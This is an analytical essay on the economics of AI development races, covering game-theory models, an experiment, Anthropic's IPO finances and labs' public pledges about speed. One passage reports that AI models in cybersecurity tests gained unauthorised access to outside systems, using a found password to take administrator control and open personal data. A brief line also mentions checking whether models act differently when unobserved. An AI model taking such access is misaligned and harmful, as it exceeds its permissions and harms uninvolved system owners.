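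The λ in the opening example is the sum of these chances over all rivals. Five rivals that would each take five years put the same pressure on a developer as one rival that would take one year, so a developer can have reason to hurry even when no single rival looks close.

Loury also explained why firms in a race spend more than they would jointly choose. When one firm spends more, it raises its own chance of winning, partly by lowering the other firms' chances. It counts the whole increase as a gain, but the firms as a group gain only because the prize arrives earlier. For the same reason, too many firms enter the race.

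Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can push innovation beyond what is best for society. They also found that research may be too fast and take too little risk. By risk they meant the uncertainty of the research projects that firms choose, so this finding does not suggest that competition makes disasters less likely.

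Patent races are an imperfect comparison for AI. Rushing to win a patent mostly wastes money, and customers may be glad to have the product early, but rushing to build AI might do lasting harm. A patent also legally bars imitators, and AI developers have no equivalent protection for a more capable model. They gain less from being first if rivals can soon copy what they build.

Economists do not agree that competition always speeds up innovation. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition between existing products reduces innovation compared with a monopoly. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, calls the subject controversial and explains that a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit with the research and without it. Competition can raise or lower that difference. The narrower result that matters here is that when most of the reward goes to whoever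 is first, rivals will move faster than they would if they could decide together.

### When everyone shares the disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why a danger to everybody may not make everybody careful. If a rival's launch would hurt a developer as much as its own launch would, the developer suffers the same expected harm whether it goes first or second, so the harm doesn't affect its choice between the two.

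This is easy to check with the formulas in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). Let *V* be the value of the market, *S* the share that goes to whoever comes second, π the chance that the AI is safe, *D* the loss from a disaster and *I* the cost of launching.

- Going first is worth (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- Going second is worth *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

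Subtracting one expected payoff from the other removes *D*, so going first is better whenever *V* is more than *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π). Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be safe, the second firm gets a tenth of the market, launching costs $10 billion and a disaster would cost each firm $1,000 billion. Going first is then better than going second if the market is worth more than about $16 billion, but going first makes money on average only if the market is worth more than $292 billion. If the market is worth $100 billion, the firm that goes first can expect to lose $138 billion, and the one that goes second $192 billion. *Strategic Preemption* calls the range in which firms launch at an expected loss the "suicide region".

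Somebody launches under both options. If waiting could lead to nobody launching, the developer would be comparing a loss of $138 billion with no loss at all, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed between those limits. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's grows.

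Suppose safety advances at a speed of 0.5, and that a firm developing at full speed adds 2 to the growth rate of its own profits and takes 1 off its rival's. If both race, each firm's profits grow at a rate of 1. If both keep pace with safety, they grow at 0.5 with no risk. Racing together therefore gains each firm 0.5, and they are better off pacing if the rate of disaster while racing is above 0.5. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up half of its own contribution of 2 by slowing down, so it does so only if the rate is above 1. This gives three cases:

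- Below 0.5, both firms race.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, because each firm does best by doing what the other does.
- Above 1, even a leader with a rival that always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing but can get stuck in a race, and they need to cooperate to get out. When safety research is faster, firms give up less by holding back. If safety advanced at 0.9, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The model also implies that firms will race if they think a disaster is unlikely, whatever the real risk is.

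The two models differ over whether one company's restraint changes the chance of disaster. It does if the other companies are well behind or would slow down too, but not if one of them is about to launch an equally dangerous system anyway.

### How much faster is a race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to research. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

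Gan explains the gap by asking how much danger another month's delay would have to remove before a developer accepted it. The answer for a racing developer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is now the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's numbers this comes to about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 comes from each developer counting only its own third of the danger, and the other 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Under the common rule only the 0.25 remains, since nobody can gain by overtaking.

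These figures are weaker evidence about real companies than they seem. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. Gan therefore built the race into the model. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce that race. A one-year head start would have to multiply a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, which isn't outlandish. The 69 months are harder to believe, because they require developers to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on research.

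The conclusions also depend on the starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap in risk, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms moves resources towards speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, which is close to the suicide region.

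### How people play the game

All of these models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had them choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player a step and a half and earned more immediately, but it added to the risk that the player would lose everything after winning. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know when it would end. The experimenters set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

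Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the round before. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices, and they were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, though the researchers had predicted they would be.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead seemed to take fewer risks, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Players' response to their opponent's last move was much more consistent across versions of the analysis. It fits the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each side does what the other does.

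The volunteers were not running companies, and an accident harmed only the player who had taken the risk. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with the people who decide how fast AI companies go. Language models aren't a good substitute for them. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and found no common strategy. The models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race.

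### Where the assumptions hold

The models make four main assumptions: the race has one winner, everyone knows where it ends, more safety means less speed, and a disaster harms everyone. None is entirely true of AI, though some matter more than others.

Several AI companies can earn money at once, so coming second is worth something. This makes a large difference in Gan's model, where the developers would take 29 months instead of 18 if an early finish mattered half as much. How much coming second is worth depends partly on how closely followers can keep up in practice.

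A rival can also give a company a reason to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can launch early or do more testing first. If the firms' systems are similar, a launch by one reveals whether the other's is safe. When in-house tests are poor, each firm may therefore wait for the other to launch. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. This assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice better than it fits a system that has escaped its developer's control.

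The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model still race when the risk is low, even though they have no final prize to win, only profits that depend on who is ahead. Without a final prize, a firm that is a month late loses about a month in the lead instead of everything. It would lose much more if recursive self-improvement made leads compound.

Safety work often slows development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. But some safety work also improves the product. Customers will pay more for a coding agent that follows instructions than for one that sometimes deletes their files, so developers would do that work without outside pressure. The trade-off is greatest for work that customers never notice, such as checking whether a model would behave differently without signs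 that it was being watched.

There is also no reason to wait unless waiting makes AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it does, because slower development gives researchers more time to study systems at each level of capability before the next one arrives. Others think that safety work is most useful just before a dangerous system exists, so developers should get close and then stop. If so, *k* in the opening example is small early on. If *k* were 0.1 a year instead of 0.7, a developer facing a 50% risk would launch immediately even without a rival.

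*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls on the developer that skipped precautions. A company in such a race has less to fear from a reckless rival, because the rival may ruin itself. Lawsuits and lost customers would hurt only the reckless developer, but an engineered pandemic or a loss of control would hurt other companies too.

The difference matters for policy because private losses do not cancel out as shared ones do. Suppose the firm that went first in the earlier example would also owe $100 billion in damages after a disaster. Going first would then be better than going second only if the market were worth more than $47 billion, up from $16 billion. *Strategic Preemption* also finds that private liability slows the race, though a court would struggle to collect damages after the worst disasters.

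### Is it a race at all?

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, has objected for years to treating AI as an arms race. She wrote in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She returned to the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that going fast isn't necessarily in the companies' own interest just because they are doing it and say they are racing.

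This is a strong objection to the idea that companies *should* race, but a weaker reason to predict that they won't. A firm in the suicide region would be better off if nobody launched, but if it is sure that somebody will, it does better by launching first. A developer that trusts its own safety work and distrusts everyone else's will also believe it is in a race, even if both judgments are wrong. Grace allows for this, accepting that people may build dangerous AI because they misjudge it or because the harm comes later.

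In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she also disputes that valuable technologies are inevitable. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Economic pressure can also take years to have an effect even when nobody is blocking a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Similarly, developers could have scaled up the transformer years earlier than they did.

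One reply is that most of these technologies gave no lasting lead to whoever developed them first, and that a national regulator could stop every company in its country at once. Grace's best counterexample is the genetic modification of people, which might make a country more competitive. Hardly anyone pursues it, even though countries never made an explicit agreement to avoid it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But the benefits of editing embryos would take decades to appear, whereas a better AI model brings in money within weeks. Her examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely for a technology as heavily funded as AI.

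The main argument on the other side, which Grace attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that pressure to slow down will work best on the most careful companies, so the reckless ones will build AGI first. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this. In the model, if a careful leader's advantage shrank from 0.4 to 0.1, its safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The argument is much weaker against a slowdown that applies to every developer, because that would not change the gaps between them.

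In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage companies to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict between countries. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation instead.

The models show how talk alone could do this. A developer acts on what it believes λ to be. If its rivals are five years away but it thinks they are one year away, it will launch immediately instead of waiting nine months. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, expecting a race is enough to cause one. Talk of enemies might also increase enmity, which lowers the level of safety a leader can maintain.

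People may talk about an AI race because there is one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree. They describe companies competing for a limited number of skilled researchers, and China announcing that it aimed to lead the world in AI. A company would be wrong to ignore real competitors because it dislikes the metaphor.

Competition between companies is easier to document than a race between countries. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the United States and China are not in an AI race, and that such a race would not be worth running if they were. They note that President Trump began his term by rescinding an order that had required AI companies to report basic safety information, and that six months later the White House published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". That title offers a justification for similar decisions in the future, though it didn't cause the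 earlier one.

Developers could correct mistaken beliefs about their rivals if they could see what they were doing, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If rivals are secretive, a developer has to guess how close they are to AGI, and it will tend to guess that they are close if it fears losing more than it fears launching too early.

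## How customers, investors and imitators affect the pace

Unlike the firms in most race models, real developers earn and need money before they reach AGI. A better AI system attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the chips that train the next one. This rewards speed as long as customers will pay more for a better system and rivals can't quickly offer the same thing for less.

### The loop in Anthropic's accounts

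Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it listed on the stock market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives these figures from its amended prospectus:

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
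| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Operating margin without stock-based pay and charitable charges | 19% | 15% |

Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Much of the growth came from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year before, according to the retention figure in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

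Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't mean that customers pay less than it costs to serve them. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, because it had underestimated how much it would need.

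Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases have since grown to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and they run for about two decades. Spread evenly, the payments would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

These contracts make a slowdown expensive because customers can cut their spending faster than Anthropic can cut its costs. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could default on other agreements and have to repay debts early or lose access to its chips.

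Suppose that all growth comes from new models and that revenue would otherwise keep rising 47% a quarter. By a rough calculation, releasing every future model six weeks late would then lower revenue at any later date by about 16% (1 − 1.47^(−6/13)). On a quarter's revenue of $17 billion, that is $2.8 billion, while the minimum payments stay the same. The true loss is probably smaller, because existing models keep winning customers.

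The figures for OpenAI are older and less exact. Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, and that stake reduced its profits by $3.1 billion in a single quarter of 2025, which implies that OpenAI lost more than $11 billion in three months. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Anthropic's quarterly figures imply that its share was between $46 billion and $68 billion, which leaves $32 billion to $54 billion for OpenAI. Even the top of that range is less than a third of the average yearly payment under the commitments Altman described, unless OpenAI has since cut them.

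Alphabet and Meta depend less on this loop, since they can pay for training with advertising profits. Neither publishes separate accounts for its frontier models, so outsiders can't tell how long either would keep training if its models earned little.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

News reports usually give $81 billion as the amount Anthropic raised in November 2026. That figure covers only the 980 million shares that the company and some existing shareholders first offered at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026, pricing announcement). The banks that managed the sale then bought another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and the shareholders who sold received the rest (Anthropic, 2026, closing announcement).

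Another $26.0 billion came from a private sale of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so some of their money will probably return to them as orders. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it, and expects about $121.3 billion from it for cloud computing. A slowdown at Anthropic would therefore help Google's AI researchers but might hurt its cloud business.

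Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together, these sums would cover about 30% of its commitments, and customers or later investors will have to supply the rest.

Anthropic can afford to wait a few months. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards of AI companies should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. At the average rate above, 90 days of Anthropic's commitments would cost $11 billion, which it could pay many times over even if it earned nothing. It might not be able to afford a delay of several years, because it made the commitments on the assumption that revenue would keep growing.

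#### What the prospectus tells investors

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic's prospectus devotes 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. One of these risks is that Anthropic may choose not to sell what it has built. Sharma explains that a team inside the company analyses whether each new model could help cyberattackers, and that Anthropic may delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use depending on the result.

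A warning of this kind makes waiting legally safer. If a company tells investors before they buy shares that it may hold back a product, shareholders who lose money when it does so will find it hard to argue that it misled them. But Anthropic didn't promise to hold anything back. It also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures.

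Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to speed up. He argues that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it, and that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. But about a month later Anthropic delayed its own pretraining run without agreement from anyone else, so either its position had changed or the lawyers had described it cautiously. The plan to automate research is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic added to the November version that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

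#### Who could make it speed up

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against other interests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies these as the interests of people the company materially affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could defend a costly delay on those grounds, but they could probably defend refusing one too, because their duty is to balance these interests, not to put safety first.

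Control of the board matters more. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't replace the board even if they all wanted faster releases. The chip and cloud companies that bought shares privately have no votes in most circumstances.

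Outside shareholders would also struggle to make Anthropic more careful. Sharma explains that they can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they hold at least 10% of a certain class of votes for at least a year beforehand and throughout the case. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So the trust can check the founders only while enough employees agree with it, and many employees own shares.

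Investors can sell their shares, which can lower the share price. Anthropic then raises less from each new share, and its employees' shares are worth less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status might itself lead some investors to pay less.

### The day the shares jumped

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% ($14.57) to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to the Associated Press. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) points out that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, whom the company had once counted among its closest allies.

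The rise counts against the simplest view of markets, that investors punish any developer that slows down, but it is weak evidence for anything else. It was only the shares' seventh day of trading, so nobody knew how much the price normally moved in a day. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that the price had fallen below $83 the week before. It had therefore recovered by more than 10% before the announcement. It was up about 8% early on the day of the announcement and roughly doubled that gain by the close.

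Investors also had several pieces of news to react to. In the same essay, Amodei proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals, described a pause in general releases, and said the company was moving staff to safety work. Some investors may have expected friendlier regulators. Others may have guessed that a company willing to wait was holding back something very good. Investors may also have thought that chips not needed for pretraining could replace some of the expensive short-term computing power and improve the next quarter's results.

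A fall of 16% would have been equally inconclusive. To separate these explanations, we would need to study several delays by different companies and compare their share price movements with those of other technology companies on the same days.

### Researchers can leave

Developers compete for staff as well as for customers. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. People who get offers that large can choose an employer whose pace they like, and some have left because they thought their employer was too cautious or not cautious enough.

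Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google in 2021 because of its caution. Google would not release a chatbot that Shazeer had helped build, so Shazeer co-founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Three years later Google brought Shazeer back through a deal that *The Wall Street Journal* put at $2.7 billion. By contrast, Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years before, partly over how to build AI safely.

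Staff can also overrule a board. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of going too fast, so the episode doesn't show what staff thought about speed. But it does show that formal authority gives a board little power if nearly all the staff can leave, and Anthropic's trust has the same weakness.

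A slowdown puts more strain on some teams than on others. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that improve capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Some will welcome the change, but those who joined to train the biggest models may not, and rivals would be glad to hire them. If they leave for a rival, Anthropic slows down and the rival speeds up, which narrows the gap between them.

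These departures are too few to show which pressure is stronger. They suggest that a developer with a reputation for safety would lose fewer staff by slowing down than one that recruited people by promising to build AGI first. For the same reason, the developer known for safety may lose more of them if it breaks its promises.

### A lead that doesn't last

A developer gains more from being first the longer it stays ahead. If a new model earned an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matched it, the developer could spend up to $12 billion on the advance and still break even with a 12-month lead, but only $3 billion with a three-month lead.

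Followers now catch up quickly. Some release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from test scores that on 3 December 2026 the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag depends on the skill: in October, Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the American developers from each other, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

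All the measured gaps compare public models, so they understate a developer's lead if it has a better model it hasn't released, as several now do. General test scores may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because followers can aim at the tests and don't have to invent the methods.

Short leads should make developers more willing to wait, because they lose less by coming second. In the earlier example, a developer with a rival about a year away launched at once. If the developer would still get 80% of the prize after the rival succeeded, it would wait about 19 months. In this respect, pressure from imitators should slow developers down, whereas pressure from rivals in a winner-takes-all race speeds them up.

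A developer with large fixed payments needs high prices, and it can charge them only while its model is better than the free or cheap alternatives. When followers catch up faster, it has to improve its models more often to maintain its income. Anthropic's accounts show some of this pressure. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue growth. Amodei acknowledges that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

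Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much a company has committed to pay. A developer with few commitments can let others fund an advance and copy it a few months later, as Microsoft and Amazon seem ready to do. Anthropic has committed to pay $895 billion, which it can't easily do on a follower's profit margins.

Imitation also affects when developers release their models. Rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, but only if they can query it. A developer that keeps its best model inside the company denies rivals this training data and can still use the model for research. This is one commercial reason to delay release while developing at full speed.

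### Customers who want something cheaper

A company that uses AI to sort invoices gains little from a model that can also prove theorems, and would rather have one that makes fewer mistakes and costs half as much. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on the race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If most customers have similar needs, developers can make money by improving older models, and slowing work on more capable ones costs them less than their leaders fear.

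Anthropic's slower growth is some evidence against this view. Mowshowitz attributes it largely to a period when rivals' models were better in practice, though seasonal demand and customers' worries about how Anthropic stored their data may also have contributed. At least some customers do switch when another company has a better model. These are probably buyers of coding agents, who spend heavily and for whom a small gain in ability saves hours of an engineer's time.

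Customers seem to pay for more capable models when the work is hard and choose cheaper ones when it is easy. This pattern would slow the race to build AGI only if easy work grew to provide most of the revenue.

### Accidents, lawsuits and regulators

Accidents can cost developers money even before they sell a model. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case the model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models were pursuing aims of their own, but the owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in a test.

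Regulators have started to ask about such events. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. A case that nonprofits including Public Citizen brought in San Francisco on 12 November goes much further. It asks the court to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *Claims Journal*, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), explains that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. (Another group of plaintiffs has sued over the companies' public support for slowing down.)

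A court is unlikely to use a consumer law to stop a whole industry, but the suit still changes the incentives slightly. A company leader who warns that AI might be catastrophic now gives plaintiffs evidence. Some companies may respond by taking more care, and others by giving fewer warnings.

Ordinary liability works best on accidents of moderate size. A developer that expects to pay for a client's deleted database will spend money to prevent the loss. The threat is weaker for the largest accidents, because damages can't take more than a company has. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a disaster that did $10 trillion of harm would cost Anthropic's owners no more than one that did $1 trillion. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives them no reason to prevent the other $9 trillion of harm.

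Insurers could in principle discourage recklessness by refusing to cover reckless developers or charging them more. But Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, has the capacity to cover.

### Shipping products and reaching AGI

Customers press developers to ship products that work this quarter at a price they can justify, and most don't care whether those products bring AGI closer. The pressure to reach AGI comes from founders and researchers who believe in it, and from investors who hope the first developer to build it will earn far more than today's customers pay.

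Companies will pay most for better coding agents, which the developer's own researchers also use to build the next model. This makes it unusually hard for Anthropic to slow down, because the work that earns its income also drives recursive self-improvement.

Serving customers and researching new capabilities can compete for the same chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) illustrate this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* with an invented developer that normally spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities research. To slow down, it cuts that share to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. A company that did this could slow its progress towards AGI while selling more than before, at least until its models fell behind.

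The slowdown would also be temporary unless the developer kept cutting the share of its computing power that goes to capabilities research. In this example, that research gets 3.3 times less computing power than it otherwise would. If the developer's total computing power grew 2.5× a year, as the world's supply of AI chips does, research would be back to its original amount after about 16 months, even with its share still at 20%.

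Product work can also take staff away from research. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" after Google released a strong new model, and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of projects such as advertising and shopping agents. Engineers who are making a chatbot faster and more reliable aren't looking for new training methods, so a company under heavy pressure from customers may do less of the speculative research that AGI could require. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, doubts that such pressures will produce a slowdown, because the companies' incentives work against it.

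A fall in demand could speed up AI development at first, even though it would cut the income that pays for chips. A developer committed to minimum payments for chips would still have them, and with fewer customers to serve, it could use them for research at almost no extra cost. Its leaders might also see a much better model as the only way to win customers back. Progress would slow only later, once the company could no longer pay for the chips it had ordered.

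## What developers have said and promised about speed

The leaders of AI companies have often explained why they go fast. They mostly say that a careless rival would otherwise build AGI first, that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that society copes better with many small steps than with one large one. Several companies have also promised to stop under certain conditions. These promises are easier to check than the reasons, because the companies have revised them publicly.

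### OpenAI's pledge to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

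In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards careful rivals, which would leave it no reason to cut safety to beat them.

OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI has two weaknesses. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. The pledge also works only if one developer is clearly ahead, and when the top developers are only months apart, each can say that it expects to reach AGI first. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have influence, which gives it a reason to keep competing until the pledge requires it to stop.

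The two-year condition may already be met if one rival's forecast is right. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), Amodei said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that models as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields would arrive within two to four years. OpenAI has not announced that it will step aside for anyone. It might reply that it doubts the forecast or doesn't think Anthropic is ahead.

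It is unclear whether the pledge still stands. OpenAI published a new set of principles in April 2026 without it, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. But OpenAI did not formally withdraw the pledge, and the Charter was still on its website in June. Also in April, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. The 2018 Charter responded to much the same fear, but it would have reduced the number of competitors as AGI came close, whereas Altman now wants more people to have the technology.

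*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business. Some critics also cite this change, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the mission in the 2018 Charter, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", didn't contain the word either.

### Many small steps

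Altman explained OpenAI's strategy more fully in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that a gradual transition to AGI is safer than a sudden one. If OpenAI keeps releasing somewhat better models, he wrote, people and governments have time to adapt, and the company can learn from mistakes while they are still small and avoid having only one chance to get things right.

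This is an argument for releasing models early. It doesn't follow that a company should develop them quickly, since it could release every model promptly and still train a new one only every three years. Altman defended working on capabilities by saying that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, though he added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase.

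Altman also wrote in the essay that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", and that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power. OpenAI did not say in 2023 what would count as a critical juncture. The idea of shared limits was therefore already years old at OpenAI when he and Brockman asked for them in November 2026.

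In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared Altman's essay to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, because Altman called the risks potentially existential. But Alexander is right about the main problem with the essay as a promise, which is that OpenAI can always say the time has not yet come.

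### The overhang argument

In his most direct argument for speed, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was to reach AGI soon and have a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual move from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One reason was that an early start would leave "less of a compute overhang". The passage is quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on LessWrong.

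An overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could use for AI but have not yet used. People often extend the idea to unused research. The argument runs as follows:

1. Chips improve and become more plentiful every year, and researchers keep finding better methods, even if nobody is training a frontier model.
2. If developers stop training, the unused chips and ideas pile up.
3. When training resumes, developers can use all of them at once, so the next model is a much bigger advance than usual.
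4. Nobody gets to study the models that would have come in between, and society has less time to adapt to each advance.
5. A given level of AI also becomes cheaper to build, so more groups can build it and it is harder for them to agree on limits.

The trends given earlier, about 5× a year for training compute and 3× for efficiency, show how much depends on the first step. Suppose every developer stops large training runs for exactly a year and then starts again at full speed:

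| What keeps growing during the pause | Effective compute of the next model, compared with the last | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and methods | 15× | None |
| Computing power only | 5× | 5 months |
| Methods only | 3× | 7 months |
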